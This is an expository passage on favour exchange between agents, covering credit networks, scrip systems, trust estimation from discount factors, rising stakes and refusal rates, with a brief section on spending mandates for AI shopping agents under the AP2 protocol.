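Credit can still build up where it doesn't help the agent who needs a favour. Dandekar and colleagues study a network in which, at each step, a random agent needs one favour from another and fails to get it if no path between them has spare credit. They assume that any two agents are equally likely to need help from each other. They compare the failures with those under a common currency, where a single issuer hands out the same total credit as tokens that everyone accepts.

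In a chain, if the limits on a link add up to c (here a number of IOUs, not the cost of a favour), the link has credit in the required direction c/(c + 1) of the time. A request succeeds only if every link on its path has such credit. In the example c is 10, so requests between neighbours succeed 91% of the time and requests between Alice and Carol succeed 83% of the time. Over a path of 20 links, 15% of requests would succeed.

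With a common currency, a request fails only if the agent making it has no tokens. When n agents share C tokens, a fraction (n − 1)/(C + n − 1) of requests fail. The three agents in the chain would share 20 tokens, and 9% of their requests would fail, compared with an average of 12% in the credit network.

The shape of the network matters more as the network grows. The table shows the share of requests that fail with n agents and capacity c on each link, leaving out constant factors.

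| Shape | Credit network | Common currency |
|---|---|---|
| Star, with one agent linked to all the others | 1/c | 1/c |
| Every agent linked to every other | 1/(nc) | 1/(nc) |
| Line | nearly all fail; about c/n² succeed | 1/c |
| Ring | nearly all fail; about c/n succeed | 1/c |

Real networks are rarely so regular. For random networks, Dandekar and colleagues conjecture that credit performs within a constant factor of a common currency, and they support this with simulations. In networks of 200 agents with a capacity of 1 per link, more than 90% of requests succeeded once agents had about 25 neighbours each. Each agent in these networks had extended credit for only 12 or 13 favours on average, although it could ask 199 others for help. With ten neighbours each, the success rate was about 78% in purely random networks and 75% in networks where a few agents had many links, and the number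 of agents made almost no difference. Raising the capacity of each link from 1 to 10 cut failures from roughly 20% to 2%.

These figures are encouraging, but the simulated agents have no aims. They never take more than they give in the long run, never refuse to pass on a payment and never withdraw a credit line. A real non-reciprocator would use up the credit of the neighbours who trusted it. For example, after Carol has taken five favours from Alice and left, Bob cannot ask Alice for anything until he has worked off Carol's debt.

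The limits also constrain honest groups. Dandekar and colleagues mention that an early use of credit networks was to model budgets in auctions. A seller has several identical items, each bidder wants one, and payments can reach the seller only along credit links. Suppose an item costs 4 and two bidders can pay the seller only through Bob. If the seller will accept at most 5 from Bob, only one of them can buy. Choosing the winners who value the items most within such group budgets is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best choice. The auction mechanism for this setting guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. It charges only what the network can carry, and bidders do best by bidding truthfully.

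### Paying for favours with tokens

An artificial currency, or scrip, avoids long paths because everyone accepts the same token. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) analyses a system in which one agent at a time needs a favour and any agent able to do it can volunteer. The system picks a volunteer at random, and the agent receiving the favour pays that volunteer one token.

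A sensible agent works when it has few tokens and stops when it has enough. An extra token becomes useful only when the agent would otherwise have run out, and a favour that far ahead is worth less than one today. If δ is the value of a favour next round relative to one now, and J is the number of rounds before an agent with a given number of tokens runs out, the agent should be willing to hold that many as long as

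c ≤ b × E[δᴶ],

where E denotes the expected value. With b = 3 and c = 1, it keeps working while the expected discount factor is at least one third. The largest holding that passes this test is the agent's threshold. Kash and colleagues prove that in large groups of patient agents, a threshold is very nearly the best strategy if the others use thresholds too, even for an agent who can see how many tokens everyone has.

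The threshold limits the agent's count balance with the group as a whole. An agent that starts with m tokens and stops doing favours when it holds k never does more than k − m favours beyond those it has received, however many partners it has. A non-reciprocator can buy only m favours before it runs out of tokens. Kash and colleagues recommend that newcomers start with no tokens, so that agents can't get a fresh supply by leaving and rejoining.

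The difficulty is choosing how many tokens to issue. Kash and colleagues retell the story of the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, whose members paid one another in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. Coupons were scarce at first, so couples stayed at home to save them, which left others no chance to earn any. The co-op issued more, and babysitting revived. But then it issued too many, so most couples felt they had enough, and those who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

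The model reproduces both problems. Suppose every agent stops working once it has four tokens. With an average of one token per agent, the formula for how tokens spread through the group implies that about 46% of agents have none at any given time, so their requests fail. With two tokens per agent the figure is 20%, and with three it is 5%. With four, everyone has reached the threshold and nobody works. The system actually crashes before the average reaches four, because agents lower their thresholds as tokens become easier to earn. Kash and colleagues prove that the system performs best just below a critical average number of tokens, and that above it agents who use thresholds do no favours.

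A designer therefore has to keep the supply of tokens somewhat below the best level, which depends on who is in the group. Altruists, who help without payment, have the same effect as extra tokens. A few make everyone better off, but too many leave the others with no reason to work. In one example, each agent can meet 1% of requests and makes about one request a day, and a helper loses a tenth of what the recipient gains. With more than 1,145 altruists, nobody else has any reason to volunteer, but the altruists leave only about one request in 100,000 unmet, so this crash would do little harm. A smaller number of altruists can do more harm if the system is already near its critical point, because they can cause others to stop working but are too few to replace that work.

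Hoarders, who collect tokens for their own sake, have the opposite effect. They take tokens out of circulation, so more of the other agents run out. But because hoarders never stop working, they can prevent a crash. A designer who knows the size of either group can offset its effect by changing the token supply.

Kash and colleagues also found that agents who secretly pool their tokens usually help everyone, because a member who runs out can borrow from the rest and still make a request. They suggest building in loans so that all agents get this benefit, but loans would need protection against abuse. A credit network is one way to provide that protection, since each lender sets its own limit.

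### Money against reciprocity in a simulated population

Tokens do well in a direct contest with other rules, at least in the one that Ferraciolli, Renzini and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil's Dung?*, simulated. They divided 500 agents equally among five strategies:

- Unconditional cooperators always help.
- Defectors never help.
- Direct reciprocators answer each partner's refusal with one refusal of their own.
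- Indirect reciprocators help anyone with a positive reputation score, which rises by one when an agent helps and falls by one when it refuses.
- Money users help only partners who can pay them a token.

At every step, each agent decided whether to help one random partner. One randomly chosen agent could then switch strategy, and was more likely to adopt one that had just done well. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 1.25 to 100, depending on the simulation. The starting supply of tokens ranged from one for every four agents to 500 per agent. The researchers ran each of the 117 combinations 100 times for 30,000 steps.

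Money users came to dominate at every benefit level across a wide range of token supplies. When tokens were scarce, they still dominated but rarely helped, because most partners couldn't pay. With a benefit of 2, the share of agents helping rose towards 100% as the supply increased, but cooperation became fragile again when the supply was extremely large, because defectors could keep buying favours with their starting tokens without having to earn any. When the benefit was high, even a large supply did no damage.

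Money users won by keeping tokens among themselves. Only they demanded payment, so every token that another agent spent went to a money user, and the other agents eventually ran out. Money users then stopped helping them, but reciprocators went on helping money users until the refusals showed up in their memories or reputation scores. Ferraciolli and colleagues note that money users were exploiting reciprocators at this stage, much as defectors would. The result did not depend on this exploitation, since money users also won when the starting population had no reciprocators.

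The simulation put direct reciprocity at a disadvantage, however. With 500 agents and random pairing, an agent decides whether to help a particular partner about once every 500 steps, and each agent has a chance to switch strategy about as often. A direct reciprocator may therefore be punishing an agent that has already become more cooperative. Indirect reciprocators were also at a disadvantage, because they lost reputation even for refusing to help a defector. The simulation is therefore good evidence for tokens in a large crowd of near-strangers, where the argument for them is already strongest. It provides little evidence about small groups whose members meet often, and it did not include a running balance with a tolerance for missed favours.

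### Who stands behind the credit

One objection to a currency is that it needs an issuer and an enforcer, whereas a giver can keep a private balance without anyone's cooperation. This is largely true of tokens. Someone has to set the supply, which depends on costs and preferences that the issuer can only estimate, and someone has to prevent forgery. The simulated agents had a perfectly reliable ledger. Ferraciolli and colleagues accept that with money, agents have to trust the institutions that run the currency instead of individual partners.

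A credit network needs no central issuer, because every agent issues its own IOUs. It also needs no courts, because agents set each credit limit knowing that the neighbour may never pay, and a neighbour that defaults loses its credit, just as a non-reciprocator does under a pairwise balance. But neighbours still need a record of their debts that both accept, which Bitswap's ledgers failed to provide. If one agent's favours are worth more than another's, neighbours also need to agree on exchange rates that are consistent around any loop of agents.

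Deposits can replace trust. *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents* (2019) describes the Lightning network, which speeds up cryptocurrency payments, as a credit network in which the parties put money in escrow. Payments travel along paths and use up capacity as they do in the chain of Alice, Bob and Carol, but nobody has to trust a neighbour to be solvent. However, agents must have money to lock up before they can deal with each other, which excludes newcomers who can offer only future favours.

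### Spending limits for AI agents

AI agents that buy things for people already work under spending limits. For example, under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate" that sets conditions for purchases the agent makes while the user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an instruction to buy two concert tickets but spend no more than $1,000. The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range for the payment amount, a total budget for repeated payments, and lists of permitted sellers and payment methods.

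Under version 0.2 of AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, these limits are enforced by the company that supplies the payment details, not by the agent. The company must check each payment against the user's conditions before releasing the details, and the check must run in ordinary program code without relying on a language model. The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the limits, like the value balance, are meant to hold whatever the agent is trying to do.

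AP2 authorises payments but doesn't extend credit. It leaves the choice of payment method open, so users aren't limited to prepaid money. The first version supports credit and debit cards, so any loan comes from a bank to the human user. The specification has no credit line from one agent to another, and its scope does not cover one shopping agent passing its spending authority to another.

A budget of this kind caps what an agent can spend, so it also caps what the user can lose. Unlike a running balance, it doesn't recover when the other side delivers something useful. A seller who has given good value fifty times uses up the budget as fast as one who has cheated every time. Once it runs out, the user has to sign a new mandate before the agent can deal with either again.

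## The case for fitting the limit to the partner

A running balance recovers when a partner returns a favour, but a fixed limit gives an old friend no more leeway than a stranger. This makes the limit hard to choose. Suppose a giver has 100 partners, 20 of whom never return favours. If the balance counts favours and the limit is 2, the giver loses 40 favours to those 20 partners. It also turns down any good partner who needs three favours before having a chance to return one. Raising the limit to 6 largely solves the second problem but increases the loss to 120 favours.

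A giver that adjusts the limit can improve on both figures. If it starts every partner at 1 and moves to 6 once the partner has returned a favour, it loses only 20 favours to the non-reciprocators, and the other 80 partners soon have more leeway than before. The drawback is that a good newcomer who needs two favours in a row has to wait for the second. The giver must still decide how far to raise the limit, and on what evidence.

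### Patience as trustworthiness

A self-interested partner returns favours to receive more later, so the giver needs to know how much the partner cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, which is 0.9 per day for someone who is indifferent between $90 today and $100 tomorrow.

In 2008 Hazard proposed an adaptive tit for tat for agents who don't know each other's discount factors and whose favours vary in cost and benefit. Agents using it are cautious with strangers, and they can tell one another who is trustworthy and check past reports for deception. Mutual help is an equilibrium under this strategy, meaning that no agent gains by abandoning it while the others keep to it. Hazard found that one form of communication made agents more protective of their own payoffs.

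Hazard and Singh, in *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, later argued that a discount factor is a direct measure of trustworthiness. They call one agent more trustworthy than another if it would bear a greater cost to keep the same promise. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- An agent's trustworthiness changes slowly compared with how often agents deal with each other.
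- One agent's gains and losses are comparable with another's.
- An agent's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate events.
- Agents keep a promise only if doing so maximises their own payoff.

They also require trustworthiness to be a single, stable number. An agent that is indifferent between two sets of future events must still be indifferent if both happen a month later. Because payoffs add up, this is possible only if each period of delay multiplies every gain and loss by the same factor. Keeping a promise means accepting a loss now for a larger gain later, so agents with a factor closer to 1 will accept larger losses to keep their promises. The factor therefore ranks agents in the same order as trustworthiness does.

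Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. The fourth excludes partners who return favours out of loyalty or withhold them out of spite. Patience also doesn't guarantee honesty, and Hazard and Singh accept that a patient agent may steal if it expects to get away with it.

Damer and Gini, in *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, instead estimate how much the partner values its own payoff relative to the other agent's. Their agent plays a series of randomly generated games, each only once, and updates its estimate as it goes. A few games were enough to establish cooperation, even with partners whose behaviour changed over time. Neural-network agents can also learn to estimate a partner's debt.

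### Working out how patient a partner is

A giver can infer a partner's discount factor from the partner's choices, though it can't observe it directly. In an example from Hazard and Singh, a seller offers an item for $5. A good version costs the seller $4 and a poor one costs $1, so cheating earns an extra $3. But a cheated buyer will warn three others, each of whom would have bought one good item per period, so the seller loses $3 of profit in every later period. These losses are worth 3γ/(1 − γ) today, where γ is the seller's discount factor, so cheating is profitable only if γ is below 1/2.

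If the buyer initially considers all values of γ from 0 to 1 equally likely, its estimate is 1/2. Receiving a good item tells it that γ is at least 1/2, which raises the estimate to 3/4. A poor item would have lowered it to 1/4. If the buyer receives a good item and also learns from another buyer's experience that γ is at most 7/8, the range narrows to between 1/2 and 7/8, and the estimate becomes 11/16.

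Hazard and Singh then apply this estimate to a $10 item that costs the seller $7 to make well and $4 to make badly, where a cheated buyer would warn one other customer. They conclude that the seller will cheat, but their formula implies the opposite. The seller gains $3 once by cheating and loses $3 in every later period, so the break-even value is again 1/2, and every value in the buyer's range is at least that high.

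The same reasoning gives a limit for favours. Suppose a partner owes n favours, and the giver won't help again until the partner has worked them off at one per round. The partner pays c in each of those n rounds and then gains b − c per round from renewed exchange. This is worth doing if

c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) ≤ γⁿ(b − c)/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γⁿ ≥ c/b.

The table shows the results for b = 3 and c = 1. The last column uses Hazard and Singh's starting assumption about strangers, that every discount factor from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

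| Favours owed | Lowest discount factor at which repaying is worthwhile | Share of strangers patient enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5% |

A limit of 10 would therefore be too high for nine strangers in ten, while a partner with a discount factor of 0.99 would work off a debt of 109. This is the strongest argument for fitting the limit to the partner. A less strict giver could resume helping after a single returned favour, but it might never recover the rest of the debt.

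By the same calculation, a giver learns little from small favours. A partner who has repaid a debt of one favour a hundred times has shown only that its discount factor is at least a third, so it might still abandon a debt of two. Hazard and Singh give the example of a shop that reliably sells good office supplies. Its customers may know that its discount factor is above 0.9, but the shop could still sell them a poor office chair, because it can make more by cheating on an expensive item. Hazard and Singh criticise several earlier reputation systems for treating someone who has delivered one item as equally reliable for an order of a million.

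Some evidence of patience is available without risking a favour. A seller who doesn't know what buyers will pay can start with a high price and lower it until someone buys. If a buyer could be willing to pay any amount up to some maximum with equal probability, and buys as soon as the price is acceptable, Hazard and Singh show that the seller's best plan is to multiply the price in each period by

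(1 − √(1 − γ))/γ.

A seller with a discount factor of 0.4 cuts its price by about 44% each period, while one with a discount factor of 0.95 cuts it by about 18%. A giver could therefore estimate a seller's discount factor from its price cuts before dealing with it. But the seller might be cutting prices because it is moving house, so one observation is weak evidence.

It is also hard to tell which way of estimating trust works best. Hazard and Singh (2009) observed in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence* that, despite the large literature, researchers had no measures for comparing reputation systems directly. They proposed four measurable criteria.

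### Starting small

A giver can find out whether a partner will settle a large debt of favours only by letting the partner build one up. Starting with small favours limits the loss if the partner does not return them. In Joel Watson's model (*Starting Small and Commitment*, 2002), each player is uncertain whether the other wants lasting cooperation or would gain by betraying it, and the stakes rise over time. Two players who both want cooperation can achieve it even if they begin with very little trust, as long as the first stakes are small enough.

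The biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a rule called raise-the-stakes in *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment* (1998). A player starts with a small investment in its partner and increases it if the partner matches or exceeds it. If the partner invests less, the player lowers its own investment to match.

How quickly can the stakes rise without exposing the giver to a large loss? Suppose the first favour costs the giver 1, and every favour gives the receiver three times what it costs. Both players help in each of five rounds, and the favours grow by the same factor each time. In the sixth round, the partner takes the giver's favour without returning it, and the giver stops helping.

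| Growth per round | Giver's gain in five rounds | Cost of the sixth favour | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 62 | 32 | +30 |
| Tripling | 242 | 243 | −1 |
| Quadrupling | 682 | 1,024 | −342 |

If the stakes grow each round by a factor of no more than b/c, the benefit of a favour divided by its cost, the giver never loses more than the cost of the first favour, no matter when the partner stops. If they grow faster, the possible loss has no limit. When a favour is worth only 1.2 times its cost, the stakes can safely grow by at most 20% per round.

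Raising the stakes by a fixed amount eventually becomes safe too, because the growth slows in percentage terms. If favours cost 1, 2, 3 and so on, and are worth 1.2 times their cost, the giver can lose at most 3. This happens if the partner stops returning favours at the fifth or sixth. If the partner returns ten favours before stopping, the giver breaks even.

Rising stakes can make a partner look more patient than it is. With a discount factor of 0.3 and b/c = 3, a partner wouldn't return any favours if they all stayed the same size. But if the cost of each favour doubles from 1 to 8 and then stays at 8, the same partner returns the first three because a bigger one is coming. It then takes the favour that costs 8 and gives nothing back. The giver still finishes 6 ahead because the stakes grew more slowly than the safe rate, but the first three returns weren't evidence of lasting cooperation.

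When two sides already know what they want to exchange, they can divide it into parts. In *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems* (1995), Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed this for software agents that cannot enforce a bargain. Suppose Alice will do ten hours of translation for Bob in return for ten hours of programming. She risks losing ten hours of work if she does all of it first, but only one if they alternate hour by hour.

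Splitting a favour still leaves the problem of the last piece. Once Alice has done her tenth hour, Bob gains nothing from this exchange by doing his, and if both expect him to refuse, cooperation in the earlier hours may unravel, as it does in a game with a known last round. Bob needs some outside reason to finish, such as his reputation or the prospect of another exchange. But that reason now only has to outweigh one hour of work instead of ten, so it helps to make the last pieces especially small. Some favours, such as a lift to the airport, can't be usefully split at all.

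### Risking only what has been won

Research on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, led to a similar way of setting the stakes. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result, called the value of the game, however the opponent plays. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and a player secures it by choosing each move a third of the time. This strategy is safe but doesn't take advantage of a weak opponent. If the opponent plays rock too often, switching to paper would win more but expose the player to scissors.

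In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004), Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling studied how far a player can depart from the safe strategy. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed the idea in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2012), showing that a player who has gained from the opponent's mistakes can risk those gains and still be sure of at least the value of the game overall.

The gains must come from the opponent's mistakes, however, not from luck. Suppose a player chooses at random in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and, if it wins, bets its winnings by playing paper in the second. An opponent who anticipates this plays scissors. The player is equally likely to win, draw or lose the first round. The second round cancels a win but not a loss, so the player's expected total is −1/3. Ganzfried and Sandholm therefore count what the player's strategy would have won on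 average against the opponent's actual move, so that a lucky result doesn't count as winnings.

Favours are simpler in this respect. A giver who refuses loses nothing for certain, so it can guarantee its actual total as well as its average. Its winnings are its value balance V with the sign reversed. To risk only its winnings, it must help only if c ≤ −V, or

V + c ≤ 0.

This is the value balance with a limit of zero. Adding a stake L that the giver is willing to lose gives the original rule, V + c ≤ L. The value balance therefore already adjusts to the partner, and the giver doesn't need to estimate the partner's patience or intentions.

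The stake matters much more with favours than in zero-sum games. A player in rock-paper-scissors loses nothing by waiting for a mistake, because there is nothing to win from a perfect opponent. But two givers with no stake, or with a limit too low for a first favour, wait for each other indefinitely. Once a giver begins, a good partner's favours add to the giver's winnings, even though the partner has made no mistake.

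### A partner who builds trust and then stops

A fitted limit gives an exploiter a reason to behave well at first. The table shows how the giver fares under several rules when a partner exchanges F favours with it one for one and then stops returning them. Each rule sets the limit of a count balance. With b = 3 and c = 1, the giver's final position is 2F minus the limit.

| Limit after F returned favours | F = 1 | F = 10 | F = 100 | Largest possible loss |
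|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0 | +18 | +198 | 2 |
| 1 at first, then 6 | −4 | +14 | +194 | 4 |
| 2 + F | −1 | +8 | +98 | 2 |
| 2 + 2F | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 + 3F | −3 | −12 | −102 | unlimited |
| 2 at first, doubling each time | −2 | −2,028 | about −2.5 × 10³⁰ | unlimited |

The loss since the start is bounded if the limit rises by no more than (b − c)/c for each favour received, which is 2 in this example. A limit that rises by exactly this amount is the value balance with L = 2. If a returned favour were worth only 1.2 to the giver, the safe increase would be 0.2, so raising the limit by one per favour would be too fast. Any rule with a fixed ceiling also bounds the loss, however quickly the limit reaches it. But if the limit rises with the length of the relationship instead of the favours received, a non-reciprocator can take more and more by waiting.

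Staying within the safe rate still leaves past gains unprotected, and under a value balance the partner can exploit the giver while still returning some favours. It can return one favour in three indefinitely, because each returned favour is worth 3 to the giver, which offsets three given favours that cost 1 each. The giver then gains almost nothing, while the partner gains a lot.

One remedy is for the giver to protect part of its winnings by helping only if this would leave it no more than 2 below half its best position so far. A partner who stopped after ten mutual rounds could then take 12 more favours instead of 22, leaving the giver at +8. The giver's loss since the start would still be at most 2. If the partner had done all ten of its favours first, the giver would return 17 before stopping, so this rule is much less restrictive than a strict cap on the loss from the peak.

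The giver can also lower the limit faster than it raised it. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) models trust this way, so that betrayals lower it about three times as fast as cooperation builds it. Trust then scales how strongly an agent responds to its partner's behaviour. Cooperation emerged in 97.5% of the 15,625 combinations of settings simulated. The model also caps the size of each response, but that doesn't by itself cap the total loss.

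Lowering the limit after each unreturned favour works well against a partner who suddenly stops returning them. If the limit is 22 and falls by 3 each time, the partner gets only six more favours, and the giver ends at +14 instead of −2. But a good partner who falls ill would also lose the giver's help after six favours.

Hazard and Singh report that in their models, a self-interested agent usually loses more by inflating its reputation than it can gain by exploiting that reputation later. This is less reassuring for favours, because a partner who returns them also gains from the exchange while it builds trust. In the example with ten mutual rounds, the partner had already gained 20 before it stopped returning favours.

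A patient partner can also exploit the giver if it knows when it will leave. With 302 rounds to play against a value balance with L = 2, it can help for the first 100 and take favours in the remaining 202. It ends with 806, compared with 604 from helping throughout, and the giver ends with −2. Hazard and Singh recognise that a decision to leave at a set date can change an agent's discount factor, but the giver cannot foresee that decision from the partner's earlier conduct.

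A giver can guard against this by applying both balances at once, for example by helping only if its value balance would stay at or below 2 and its count balance at or below 10. The value balance limits the giver's loss since the start to 2, and the count balance stops the departing partner from taking more than 10 favours beyond those it has returned. To get the most from the 302 rounds, the partner would now help in the first 292, and the giver would finish with a gain of 574.

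## How many useful favours a limit prevents

Needs come in streaks, so even a partner who always repays favours will sometimes reach the limit before having a chance to return one. Each refusal then reduces the pair's combined payoff by b − c.

### Two partners with equal needs

Suppose that in each period either Alice or Bob needs a favour, each with probability one half, and the other can always provide it. Both keep a count balance and refuse once they are k favours ahead. Bob's balance goes up by one when he helps Alice and down by one when she helps him, so it follows a random walk on the 2k + 1 whole numbers from −k to k.

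In the long run, the balance spends equal time at each of these values. For example, it can't go from 3 to 4 twice without coming back in between, so it moves up and down between them equally often. A balance at 3 moves to 4 with probability one half, and a balance at 4 moves to 3 with the same probability, so the balance must be at 3 as often as at 4. The same holds for every neighbouring pair.

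A refusal happens only when the balance is at one end of its range and the agent who is behind needs help. The balance is at one end or the other in 2/(2k + 1) of periods, and the agent who is behind needs help in half of those. The share of requests that end in refusal is therefore

1/(2k + 1).

| Limit k | Share of requests refused in the long run | Refusals in the first 100 periods | Largest possible loss |
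|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33 | c |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | 2c |
| 5 | 9.1% | 8 | 5c |
| 10 | 4.8% | 3 | 10c |

Higher limits cause fewer refusals at first because the pair starts level and takes a while to reach the limit in either direction. Each increase of 1 in the limit puts one more favour at risk, but the first increases prevent the most refusals. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 prevents 13 refusals in every 100 requests, while raising it from 10 to 11 prevents fewer than one in every 200.

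*Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018) proves that the balance is spread evenly in this way when two players pay for favours with chips. Each player starts with n chips and stops helping when they hold all 2n, so this is a count balance with a limit of n. The formula also matches the failure rate that Dandekar and colleagues found for a single link in a credit network. The link's capacity is 2k if both sides set a limit of k.

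### How high self-interested agents will go

Olszewski and Safronov also prove that sufficiently patient players with enough chips can come as close as they like to exchanging every useful favour. But Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013) point out in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* that incentives restrict the number of chips for any given discount factor.

The problem lies with the agent who is ahead, because chips, like tokens, are worth less to a player who already holds many. For very patient players, the equations in Olszewski and Safronov give the value of a player's jth chip as

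[(2n − j + 1)b + jc]/(2n + 1).

With n = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, the four chips are worth 2.6, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.4. An agent does one favour to earn each chip, and even the last chip is worth more than that favour. With n = 10, the last chip is worth only about 1.1, and a little impatience makes it worth less than the favour.

Solving the same equations for less patient players gives the highest limit at which a self-interested agent would still do the last favour. If one agent or the other needs help in every period, that limit is 1 with a discount factor of 0.9 per period, 5 with 0.99 and 19 with 0.999, which gives refusal rates of 33%, 9.1% and 2.6%. Impatient agents therefore lose many useful favours even if neither fears exploitation, because they would not honour a higher limit.

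### When one partner needs more help

Now suppose that Alice needs help with probability p and Bob with probability 1 − p. The table shows the share of all requests that are refused.

| Limit k | p = 0.5 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 34% | 37% | 62% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 26% | 60% |
| 5 | 9% | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| No matter how high | 0% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

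The refusal rate never falls below |2p − 1| in the long run, because Alice can receive only as many favours as she gives, plus the limit. Over 1,000 periods with p = 0.6, she needs about 600 favours and has about 400 chances to help Bob. With a limit of 10, she can receive at most about 410, so Bob refuses nearly a third of her requests, while she grants almost all of his. Raising the limit to 50 would give her a one-time gain of 40 favours.

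Being unable to help has the same effect as needing more help. Suppose Alice and Bob each need 50 favours in every 100 periods, but illness prevents Alice from doing 30 of the 50 that Bob needs. She can return only 20, so in the long run Bob refuses 30 of her 50 requests, even though she helps whenever she can.

Credit that can be passed on solves this only if Alice gives more than she receives elsewhere. If she needs more help overall than she can give, she will run out of credit with everyone.

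Olszewski and Safronov examine unequal needs in a slightly different game. In each period there is one apple, and player one wants it more with probability θ. Whoever eats the apple gives the other player a chip, and a player with no chips has to give up the next apple. With θ = 0.6, exchanging one chip per apple achieves at most about 1/(2θ), or 83%, of the possible gains, however many chips there are. If player one instead gives a chip for an apple only with probability (1 − θ)/θ, which is two-thirds here, chips move in both directions equally often, and the players can get close to the full gains with enough chips and patience.

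Bob can do something similar by raising his limit by half a favour for every favour Alice returns. After 400 returned favours he is willing to have done about 600, which is what she needs. A non-reciprocator still gets only k favours, because it never returns the favours that raise the limit. In general, the limit has to rise by (2p − 1)/(1 − p) per returned favour. This stays within the safe rate of (b − c)/c as long as

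p ≤ b/(b + c),

or 0.75 with b = 3 and c = 1. The value balance rises at exactly the safe rate, so it also accommodates Alice up to this point.

Bob may not want to raise the limit. Over 1,000 periods, each of them gains about 800 under the one-for-one rule. If he raises the limit, he gains about 600 and she gains about 1,400. Together they are 400 better off, but Bob is 200 worse off, so he needs a reason to agree, such as the chance that he will be the needier one later. In the apple game, the more generous arrangement is an equilibrium for patient players only because breaking it ends the exchange permanently.

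If p is above b/(b + c), Bob would lose by meeting all of Alice's requests, so he can't meet them all under any rule that caps his loss. If she can never help, she gets k favours, the same as a non-reciprocator. A rule that caps his loss with every partner can't make an exception for her, because a non-reciprocator could produce an identical record. For more help, she has to rely on people willing to help her at a loss.

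### Forgiving refusals

If generous tit for tat forgives too many refusals, its partner has no reason to return favours. A partner who refuses saves c now. If the player forgives with probability q, the refusal also lowers the partner's chance of a favour in the next round from 1 to q, which costs it b(1 − q) on average. Returning favours therefore pays only if

q ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the highest such rate is two-thirds, at which the giver lost 200 over 300 rounds in the earlier example.

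A player with a longer memory can be more forgiving after a single refusal. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that a player who considers the last two rounds needs to lower its chance of helping by only c/(2b) for each refusal in those rounds. In the example, the player helps with probability five-sixths after one refusal and two-thirds after two. A partner who always refuses still receives two-thirds of a favour per round on average.

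Populations can tolerate a good deal of this as long as non-reciprocators are rare. *Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (Sadhukhan, Shukla and Chakraborty, 2021) analyses groups in which each member who helps loses c and produces a benefit b that the whole group shares equally. After a round in which everyone else helped, a member helps with probability p (here a measure of reciprocity, not need), and otherwise with probability q. The researchers asked how high q and how low p could be before constant defectors could invade.

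With b = 3 and c = 2, their formulas imply that members who always reciprocate can forgive up to 67% of the time in pairs, 50% in groups of three and 35% in groups of 20, provided the game is very long. Members who never forgive can fail to reciprocate up to 67% of the time in pairs, but only 36% in groups of three and about 4% in groups of 20. Reliability therefore matters more than strictness in larger groups. If the benefit grows in proportion to group size, larger groups can tolerate more forgiveness and more failures to reciprocate.

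*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018) studies players whose experience with one partner affects how they treat another. The more this happens, and the more neighbours each player has, the less generous players can be without giving a lone defector the advantage. These limits on generosity concern whether a strategy survives in a population, but they do not cap how much an individual giver can lose to a single partner.

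*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* proposes a stricter form of forgiveness called CORE. A CORE player keeps a counter that starts at zero, and helps only once the counter has reached a threshold t. The counter goes up by one after a round in which both players made the same choice, and down by one (but not below zero) after a round in which they differed. If the player helps and the partner refuses, the counter goes back to zero.

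When both agents refuse, they count as having made the same choice, so a non-reciprocator can get another favour just by waiting. It gets one favour in every t + 1 rounds, worth b/(t + 1) per round, compared with b − c per round from sustained mutual help. Waiting is no better than cooperating if t ≥ c/(b − c), which is the condition the paper derives for CORE to be an equilibrium.

The next table compares three rules, with b = 3 and c = 1. The last two columns assume that nobody makes mistakes.

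| Rule | Help between two players with 1% mistakes | Favours a non-reciprocator takes in 300 rounds | In 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit for tat, q = 2/3 | 98.5% | 200 | 2,000 |
| CORE, t = 5 | 90% | 50 | 500 |
| Count balance, k = 2 | 98.7% | 2 | 2 |

CORE loses so much help because each mistake leads to about five rounds of mutual refusal. It also treats its most generous partners worst. If nobody makes mistakes, a partner who always helps never gets help back, because the two choices differ in every round, so the counter stays at zero.

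CORE does better in evolutionary simulations where favours are barely worthwhile. With b only 1.2 times c, populations drawing on all 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds failed to sustain much cooperation. Adding CORE with a threshold of 8 or more raised cooperation sharply. When 50 versions with thresholds from 1 to 50 competed, a moderate threshold did best. Players with low thresholds failed to keep out other strategies, and players with high ones lost too much of each other's help.

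### Writing off old debts

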